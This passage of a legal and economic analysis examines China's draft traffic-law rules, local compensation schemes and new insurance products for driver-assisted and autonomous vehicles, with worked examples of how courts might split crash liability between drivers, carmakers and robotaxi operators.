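| 98 | The police may collect the vehicle's data after an accident, and the carmaker or importer must cooperate |
| 99 | Autonomous vehicles need compulsory insurance, under detailed rules that the State Council will write |
| 102 | The carmaker or importer must train owners and managers, state the design operating conditions truthfully and not advertise anything that contradicts them |

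Article 96 of the draft could change how courts assess defects. With driver assistance, the driver has to decide whether a snowstorm is too heavy for the system. Under the article, an autonomous vehicle must not drive itself in weather it cannot handle, so a crash in those conditions would suggest a failure by the carmaker. Article 102 requires training for owners and managers but not for people who borrow a level 3 car, who may need it more.

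### Traffic violations and compensation

Under article 97, if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light while driving itself, the carmaker or importer has to deal with the violation. A company that believes the self-driving function was unrelated to the violation must prove this. The rule concerns the police and the company, and applies even if nobody was harmed.

If the car also hits a cyclist, compensation falls under other articles. Article 91 repeats the current rule that the vehicle's side pays, and article 93 makes producers and sellers liable when a defect causes an accident or worsens the harm. Article 93 also expressly covers vehicle parts, which would help a victim sue a supplier. Neither article shifts the burden of proof to the carmaker, so the cyclist could not use article 97 to avoid proving a defect. The violation would still help prove one, because an automated system that ignores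 a red light is very likely to be unreasonably dangerous.

Zheng Fei of China University of Political Science and Law drew the same distinction in 安's *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026). He thinks the draft mainly settles administrative responsibility for violations, and that further rules must deal with compensation, product liability and crime. Cui therefore goes too far in saying that the carmaker is now responsible whenever the system is active. Zheng Zhifeng expects the rule to ease consumers' worries about using automated driving. It should ease their worries about fines, but owners probably worry more about a claim for a million yuan, and the draft offers much less reassurance about that.

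Zhang Li defends the lack of a rule on civil liability. Such a rule would have to make carmakers, service operators and system developers potentially liable, and he thinks it is too early for that. He also thinks the duty to deal with violations goes beyond paying fines, because it should push companies to fix the technology. The fines alone would hardly do so, since the draft's usual fine for a motorist is 50 to 200 yuan. Article 101, which lets the authorities suspend or ban a system that poses a safety risk, is a far stronger incentive.

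The draft barely addresses the moment when control passes from the system to a person. It does not specify how long a takeover may last or what the driver must do. Zheng Fei gives the example of a danger that arises while the system is driving and leads to a crash just as the human takes over. Because the draft's rules depend on whether the function is active, they can also lead to disputes about systems that switch off just before impact.

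The draft gives users few duties. Zhang Li worries about people who drive cars with hacked or deceived systems. Article 157 would punish anyone who alters the automated-driving function of a registered car, but it does not clearly cover a driver who leaves the software alone and fools the driver-monitoring camera. Zhang also wants level 3 cars to monitor the driver and to slow down or pull over if the driver falls asleep.

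### Local rules on who pays first

Several cities have gone further than the draft and named the person who must compensate the victim. The national pilot scheme also has its own rule:

| Rules | Who compensates the victim | Who may have to reimburse them |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | The driver; if a fully autonomous vehicle has no driver, its owner or manager | The producer or seller, if the vehicle was defective |
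| Wuhan | The owner or manager | Whoever was responsible for the accident |
| Beijing | No special rule among the provisions that Zhong Lun describes | No special rule there either |
| National pilot scheme | The operating company | The carmaker, system developer, equipment provider or safety operator, if at fault |

Shenzhen's rule is hard on a level 3 driver who used the system correctly, because the driver has to pay first and then prove a defect in a car they did not design. It is more reasonable for a robotaxi company, which has technical staff and can negotiate its rights against the carmaker in advance.

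The Beijing provisions that Zhong Lun describes cover what to do after an accident and which insurance to buy. A driver, safety operator or remote supervisor must take the necessary safety measures and quickly report the crash to the police. The parties may settle a minor accident themselves if it damaged only property and they agree on the facts. To decide who pays, a Beijing court would presumably apply article 76 of the national traffic law, and also the pilot rule if the car belongs to the national scheme.

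The pilot rule lets the operating company recover money only from a party at fault. A product liability claim would often suit the company better because it does not require fault, and the pilot rule, as a document from four ministries, cannot take that claim away. The rule also should not make safety operators pay for every small mistake, since article 1191 lets an employer recover only from an employee who acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

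The scheme is also stricter about evidence than the Opinions. Within two hours of an accident, the carmaker and the operating company must upload video, normally covering at least the 15 seconds before the crash and the 5 seconds after it. They then have three working days to give the police a report. According to 段 and colleagues, a company that fails to provide this material without good reason may be held responsible for the accident. The data clause in the Opinions sets out no comparable consequence.

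### A level 3 driver who ignores a takeover request

Suppose a privately owned level 3 car is driving itself on an expressway at 80 km/h. It detects roadworks 400 metres ahead, 18 seconds away, and asks the driver to take over. The driver is watching a film and ignores the alarm. The car is supposed to brake gently to a stop if nobody responds within ten seconds, when it would still be about 178 metres from the roadworks. A software fault prevents it from braking, and it hits a road worker, who was not at fault and suffers a loss of 1,000,000 yuan.

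The vehicle's side is fully responsible, so the compulsory insurer pays 200,000 yuan. Assuming there is no commercial insurance, 800,000 yuan remains uncovered. The court must then examine why the car did not stop. The driver neglected the main duty that level 3 leaves to a human, and would have prevented the crash by responding. The car also failed, because the Chinese classification expects a level 3 system to reduce the risk when a driver does not take over.

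A carmaker could argue that the driver should bear most of the loss, since 18 seconds is a long time to ignore an alarm. But the automatic stop exists precisely for drivers who don't respond, so their failure to respond is a poor excuse for its failure to work. A larger share for the carmaker seems fairer. The first row below assumes 70%, and the other two change the facts:

| What the vehicle's data show | Driver finally bears | Carmaker finally bears |
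|---|---|---|
| The request came 18 seconds ahead, the driver ignored it and the automatic stop failed | 240,000 yuan | 560,000 yuan |
| A defect delayed the request until 2 seconds before the roadworks | 0 | 800,000 yuan |
| The request came 18 seconds ahead, and the driver took over safely but then steered into the worker | 800,000 yuan | 0 |

In the second row, the car is 44 metres from the roadworks when the alarm sounds. Even an alert driver who reacted within a second and braked hard would need more than 50 metres to stop, and this driver, who was allowed to look away, would probably need longer.

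The ten-second wait in this example comes from the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which requires a car to wait at least ten seconds after the takeover request before starting its emergency procedure. Without a similar figure in Chinese traffic law, a court would have to rely on the manual and expert evidence to decide whether a driver had enough time to take over.

These are the shares each party ultimately bears, but the worker may collect the money differently. In Shenzhen, the driver would owe the worker all 800,000 yuan and could then seek 560,000 from the carmaker. Elsewhere, the worker could sue both under the Civil Code, and a court that applied article 1172 would order each to pay its own share. If the car had stopped in its lane as designed and a lorry had run into it, the likely defendants would be the drivers of the two vehicles, and the carmaker's liability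 would depend on the same question as in Pei's case.

### A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel

Suppose an empty robotaxi turns right and hits a cyclist who is riding straight ahead on a green light, causing the cyclist a loss of 3,000,000 yuan. The compulsory insurer pays 200,000. Under the Shenzhen rule, the operating company is liable for the remaining 2,800,000 if it owns or manages the car. A court in a city without such a rule should reach the same result, because the company controls the car and profits from it.

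Whether the company can recover the money depends on why the car turned, which the cyclist does not need to know. If the software failed to recognise a bicycle in plain view, the company can claim against the carmaker. If a technician left a sensor misaligned, or a remote supervisor told the car to proceed, the company bears the loss itself. If the misaligned sensor accounts for 25% of the loss and a software defect for 75%, the company should recover 2,100,000 yuan and bear 700,000.

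Recourse is less useful when the same firm develops the driving system and runs the taxis, as Baidu and Pony.ai do. If its own software caused the crash, the firm has nobody else to recover compensation from unless the carmaker's brakes or steering also failed. Article 97 of the draft would complicate this by holding the carmaker responsible for traffic violations, even if another company wrote the software and operates the fleet. The pilot scheme is more practical because the police notify the operating company and bring in others if the system may have caused the violation.

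A robotaxi passenger injured in the same crash would have an easier claim than the cyclist. Under article 823 of the Civil Code, a carrier must compensate injured passengers regardless of fault. The exceptions are injuries that result from the passenger's own health, or that the carrier proves the passenger caused intentionally or through gross negligence. Failing to supervise the car should not count as gross negligence, because the company sold a ride in a vehicle that needs no supervision.

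This all assumes that the company can pay. The pilot scheme requires compulsory insurance and at least 5,000,000 yuan of additional liability cover for each car, which would be enough for the cyclist. The Qingdao van had no compulsory insurance, because its operator could not obtain the ordinary vehicle licence needed to buy it. It had only a 3,000,000 yuan public liability policy. 孟 reported that the Tesla's owner had a head injury and a 240,000 yuan repair estimate, and rejected the operator's offer of 100,000 yuan.

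孟 expects article 99 of the draft to fill this gap. It should do so for robotaxis, but that is less certain for delivery vans, because article 103 leaves the management of "functional unmanned vehicles" (功能型无人车) to separate rules that government departments have yet to write. If those rules do not also require insurance, anyone hit by a delivery van will still depend on whatever cover its operator chose to buy.

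## Effects on carmakers, robotaxi operators and insurers

Three months after the Opinions took effect, no court appears to have published a decision applying the vehicle article to a crash, and no carmaker appears to have reported a cost that it attributes to the article. This is unsurprising, because courts have six months under the Civil Procedure Law to decide an ordinary first-instance case, and a dispute about driving software also needs expert evidence.

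Insurers and carmakers have nevertheless changed some practices since September 2026, mostly through projects that began before the Opinions. The best example is a new motor insurance policy for cars with driver assistance or automated driving, which 尹 and 张 (2026) describe in *国内首个智驾险落地 北汽、一汽、理想、小米等八家车企372款车型率先纳入保障范围*. The policy went on sale in Beijing in December, but the financial regulator's Beijing office had announced the project on 29 March.

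### The size of the exposure

Driver assistance accounts for most of the money at stake. In the first half of 2024, 55.7% of new cars had a level 2 system, according to ministry data that XPeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, cited in *智能网联汽车*. The share is now 70.5%, so a carmaker that matches this average and sells a million cars a year sells about 705,000 with level 2 systems.

Robotaxi fleets are tiny by comparison. Pony.ai reported 961 vehicles in November 2025 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. Baidu's service provided 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, about 34,000 a day. Both fleets have probably grown since. Each robotaxi carries more liability risk than a private car, because it is on the road for most of the day and has no driver to share the liability.

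A single software fault can affect far more cars than there are robotaxis in China. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 cars because their motorway assistance might fail to recognise, warn of or handle certain extreme situations. Tesla had recalled 1.61 million cars in China in January 2024 because drivers might misuse the automatic steering. Both companies fixed the problem with a remote update.

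### Regulators acted before the court

The government had been pressing carmakers for more than a year before the Opinions. In February 2025 the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice that tightened control over software updates and required companies to file the updates with the ministry. In April, a few weeks after the fatal Xiaomi crash, the ministry told carmakers to test driver assistance thoroughly, explain its limits and stop exaggerating what it could do. Xiaomi and other brands soon replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" in their sales material, about 16 months before the court published its advertising clause.

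A draft notice of August 2025 went further, barring companies from naming or marketing driver assistance in a way that suggested it was automated driving. The mandatory standard that takes effect in January 2027 will add technical requirements, so a carmaker that improves its driver monitoring this winter may be preparing for the standard rather than for a lawsuit.

Regulators also treat an update that removes a safety defect as a recall. The carmaker must file a recall plan and inform owners, even if no car needs to go to a workshop. This prevents a company from fixing a dangerous fault while describing the update only as "improved performance". A crash victim can also use the recall notice as evidence of a defect.

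The court's main addition is compensation for individuals. The usual fine for false advertising, which goes to the state, is three to five times the cost of the advertisement, or between 200,000 and 1 million yuan if that cost is unclear or obviously too low. If 100 buyers each proved fraud over a 20,000-yuan driving package, they would together receive 6 million yuan in threefold damages alone.

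### Decisions inside the companies

Carmakers do not need to wait for the first judgment to see which of their decisions the rules affect:

| Rule | Business decision | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Data clause | What to store, and for how long | Save the detection log, warnings and software version after every suspected collision |
| Joint-claim clause | How to monitor drivers | Record inattention, and make the car respond to it |
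| Advertising clause | What to call a feature | Use the same description in the showroom, the app and the manual |
| Defect clause | When to release an update | Test it against known failures and release it in stages |
| Defect clause, followed by recourse | What to demand from a supplier | Require access to logs and an indemnity that lasts as long as victims can sue |

In response to the data clause, a company can overwrite ordinary logs after a short period and lock the relevant ones whenever the car brakes violently, an airbag deploys or an owner reports a collision. This is better than storing everything forever, because the Personal Information Protection Law generally limits storage to the shortest time necessary and most journeys end without an accident. The trigger for locking logs should be sensitive enough to catch a collision with a pedestrian, which hardly changes the car's speed.

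Carmakers need to keep test reports and old software versions for much longer. If a carmaker delivers the last car with a particular software version in December 2028, a victim may still be able to sue in December 2038. By then the engineers who wrote the software may have left, and the company will need its records to show what it knew when it released that version.

Driver monitoring produces evidence that both the carmaker and the victim can use. If the camera detects that a driver has been looking down for 12 seconds and the car only sounds a quiet chime, the log can help the carmaker prove the driver's fault and reduce its own share of the damages. The victim can use the same log to argue that the system detected the danger and should have responded more strongly, such as by slowing the car or blocking further use of the assistance. A carmaker therefore has little to gain from monitoring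 that records a driver's inattention but does little to correct it.

Deciding when to release an update is harder. Rushing out a correction may introduce a new defect, but testing it for another six weeks leaves the old one on the road. A company can reduce both risks by warning owners immediately, switching off the affected function where necessary, and sending the new version to a small group of cars first. Regulators' filing requirements may delay the update, but the company can still warn owners in the meantime.

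Robotaxi operators, which the data clause expressly names, should keep their remote supervisors' instructions and their cleaning and calibration records, because these can show whether the operator's staff or the carmaker caused a crash. Without these records, an operator that has paid the victim may be unable to recover anything from the carmaker.

### Carmakers' promises to pay

Some companies had promised to pay for crashes involving driver assistance before the court issued its rules. 薛 (2026) describes several of these promises in *旧车险难兜新智驾 智驾兜底从“权益单”到“保单”待破局*, an article in the China Securities Journal, and notes how closely they resemble insurance. The main offers differ in what they cover:

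| Company and date | Functions | Promise | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPeng, April 2025 | Driver assistance | Up to 1 million yuan, for a fee of 239 yuan a year at launch | The owner must buy the service |
| BYD, July 2025 | Assisted parking | Losses from parking accidents in China | The car must have BYD's own driving system |
| BYD, May 2026 | City navigation assistance | All direct losses that the car's side owes or suffers, with no cap | The driver must use the system properly, and the assistance must have caused an accident for which the car is at fault |
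| Yinwang, Huawei's car-technology affiliate, June 2026 | Parking and driving | Injury and property damage, both to the car's side and to third parties | The buyer must have the advanced package and use it normally on permitted roads |

BYD's 2026 promise covers repairs to the car as well as other people's injuries and property. Its chairman, Wang Chuanfu, also said a claim would not affect the price of the owner's commercial insurance the next year. Without that assurance, an owner might pay for a small repair to protect a no-claims discount.

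These promises are wider than product liability in one respect, because the owner does not have to prove a defect. They can also be much narrower, because a driver who was not using the system properly may get nothing. Suppose a car with city navigation hits a parked car, causing 80,000 yuan of damage to the parked car and 40,000 to itself. The comparison below leaves insurance aside and assumes that a court would assign 40% of the responsibility to a proven defect:

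| Facts | Under a promise like BYD's | Under product liability |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was attentive, the assistance caused the crash, and nobody can prove a defect | The carmaker pays 120,000 yuan | The carmaker pays nothing |
| A defect and a driver reading a phone together caused the crash | The carmaker may refuse to pay | The carmaker pays 48,000 yuan |

The court wrote its joint-claim clause for the situation in the second row. A carmaker can exclude careless drivers from a voluntary promise, but it cannot use that exclusion against the owner of the parked car, who never agreed to it. The exclusion also does not remove the carmaker's liability to the driver for injuries, because article 506 of the Civil Code invalidates contract terms that would do so.

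An owner may have difficulty enforcing a carmaker's promise to pay if the carmaker decides whether the assistance caused the accident. The carmaker has a conflict of interest because it holds the logs and also has to pay. Article 473 of the Civil Code allows a court to treat a public advertisement as an offer if it is specific enough, so the buyer could sue for breach of contract. A slogan such as "we take care of everything" would be much harder to enforce than BYD's list of losses.

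The promises could also make drivers less attentive. A driver who has heard that the company pays without a cap may overlook the condition that the system be used properly. If the driver then injures a pedestrian while watching a film, the carmaker could refuse to pay under the promise, and the pedestrian's lawyer could cite the same promise as evidence that the company had encouraged too much trust in the system.

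### Who insures what today

The ordinary commercial policy for electric and other new-energy cars has three main parts, which the owner can buy separately. According to the standard wording that ZhongAn uses in its *新能源汽车商业保险示范条款（试行）*, they cover damage to the car, liability to third parties, and liability for the people inside it. The damage cover applies when the insured person or the driver is using the car, a condition that is hard to apply if the car is parking itself while its owner stands outside.

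Long Ge, co-founder of Zhongtuobang, lists other problems in 胡 (2026), *智能网联新能源车险示范条款“过审”，三端影响或重新校准*. The old terms recognise only a human driver, and insurers often refuse to pay for lidar, a laser sensor, because they treat it as a modification. Prices also ignore the software version and the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. After paying for a crash, insurers can rarely recover anything from the carmaker, which holds the accident data, so all car owners bear the cost through their premiums.

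The new Beijing policy fills some of these gaps. Fifteen insurers sell it for 372 level 2 models from eight carmakers, including BYD's competitors Xiaomi, Li Auto and XPeng. It also covers BAIC's level 3 cars and some level 4 vehicles in the city's demonstration zone. For level 2, the pilot initially covers mainly new cars, and owners of older electric cars can renew their existing policies. Petrol cars with driver assistance do not qualify.

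The main cover expressly includes motorway navigation, city navigation and automated parking, as well as charging and software updates. It defines drivers and users to include people who operate the car from outside. Owners can add cover for software and hardware upgrades they paid for, and double their limits while an automated function is active. IT之家 contrasts this with carmakers' own schemes, each of which covers only one brand.

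The doubled limit could greatly reduce the uncovered loss after a serious crash. Suppose a driver has third-party cover of 1 million yuan and a pedestrian's loss is 3 million. After the compulsory insurer pays 200,000 and the commercial insurer pays 1 million, 1.8 million is uncovered. If the limit doubles to 2 million, the uncovered amount falls to 800,000. If the function switched off a second before impact, the insurer and the owner may dispute whether it still counts as active, so even an otherwise straightforward claim may require the event record.

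This policy is still the owner's insurance and creates no new liability for the carmaker. It helps the victim most when the owner's side is liable. In 2025, Lei Jun asked for dedicated compulsory and commercial cover by 2026. Beijing has now introduced the commercial cover, in one city, but compulsory cover for autonomous vehicles still depends on the draft traffic law and its detailed rules.

Carmakers and operators can insure their own liability separately. A policy that ZhongAn registered in September 2025, *智能控制系统责任保险条款*, covers companies that develop, make, sell or operate intelligent control systems. It pays for injuries and property damage caused by design defects, software and hardware faults, lost communications and cyberattacks. It only covers claims first made against the company during the policy period, so a carmaker that stops renewing could be uninsured when somebody sues over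 an older car. The policy covers liability under Chinese law and may not cover compensation that a company has voluntarily promised customers.

For level 4 vehicles, the industry is still working out which risks it can insure. In November 2026 the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers published a white paper with more than 20 partners, including Pony.ai, Didi's self-driving business and the insurer CPIC. *《可信智驾数据赋能高级别自动驾驶保险创新白皮书》重磅发布* (汽车纵横, 2026) reports that the white paper proposes a system for carmakers and insurers to exchange trusted data. Insurers could use such a system to settle many claims without a lawsuit, but robotaxi firms would have to give them information they usually keep to themselves.

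### What insurers expect to change

New-energy car insurance is growing quickly but has been losing money. Insurers sold 34.72 million commercial policies in the first nine months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, according to 胡's industry data. Premium income rose by only 18.6%, to 129 billion yuan, so the average premium fell by about 7%, to roughly 3,700 yuan. In 2025 the sector made an underwriting loss of 5.6 billion yuan.

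If insurers recovered from carmakers an amount equal to just 1% of those nine months' premiums, they would get about 1.3 billion yuan, almost a quarter of the 2025 loss. Long predicts that insurers will pay customers first and then pursue the carmaker (先赔后追), and that carmakers will have to share a limited range of data. Under article 60 of the Insurance Law, an insurer that has paid for a loss can already take over its customer's claim against whoever caused the loss. The data clause in the Opinions should make such a claim easier to prove.

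Insurers may bring more of the important cases than injured pedestrians do, because an insurer can compare hundreds of crashes involving the same model, pay an expert and wait several years for a judgment. But minor accidents will rarely justify the expense of a lawsuit.

Liu Chunsheng, an associate professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, expects premiums to depend less on the driver and more on the car model, its driving system and its operating data. Long expects insurers to consider how safe the system is and how expensive the car is to repair. 尹 and 张 report that the Beijing policy should initially cost about as much as existing insurance, and that carmakers' technical ability will affect the price only later. If that happens, high premiums could drive customers away from a carmaker with a poor system, even if it never loses a lawsuit.

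These predictions concern the new insurance terms, and neither man presents them as effects of the Opinions. In mid-November Long expected it to take at least two or three months before insurers could sell policies under the new terms, but sales in Beijing started about three weeks later. Since 1 November 2026, a regulation has also given insurers more reason to adopt such terms by requiring them to use industry model terms in principle or explain why they do not.

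### Does clearer liability help the industry?

In its announcement, the Supreme People's Court presents its rules as good for both safety and innovation. He Xiaopeng has complained that uncertainty about compensation discourages owners from using assistance functions. In 2025 he also called for carmakers and insurers to share data and set prices according to the technology in each car.

Sales do not suggest that unclear liability held the industry back much. The share of cars sold with level 2 assistance rose by almost 15 percentage points between the first half of 2024 and 2026, before the court issued its rules. But that share doesn't measure how much drivers use the assistance, so He may still be right about use. Evidence that owners switched it on more often after September 2026 would support the court's claim better than further sales growth would.

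Liability may not make driver assistance much more expensive, because a large carmaker can spread damages over many cars. In a hypothetical example, a carmaker has a million level 2 cars on the road, and courts find a defect in 20 serious crashes a year. If the average loss is 1 million yuan and the carmaker bears 40%, it pays 8 million yuan a year, or 8 yuan per car. Ten times as many crashes would cost 80 yuan per car. For comparison, a dealer told 薛 that the price of Huawei's advanced package would rise from 12,000 to 15,000 yuan in July 2026. A large carmaker may therefore worry less about damages in individual cases than about a recall or a ban on sales.

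BYD's promise to pay without a cap also suggests that a large company can treat the cost of some crashes as a selling expense. A small supplier or a new robotaxi firm may not be able to do the same, because one bad year of claims could ruin it. Such firms depend on affordable insurance.

The Opinions may increase what carmakers pay for proven defects if more victims sue and obtain the data they need. The extra cost would fall mainly on companies with defective systems, but careful companies may also hold back useful updates until they know how courts judge driving software. The first judgments will therefore matter to the industry even if the sums are small.
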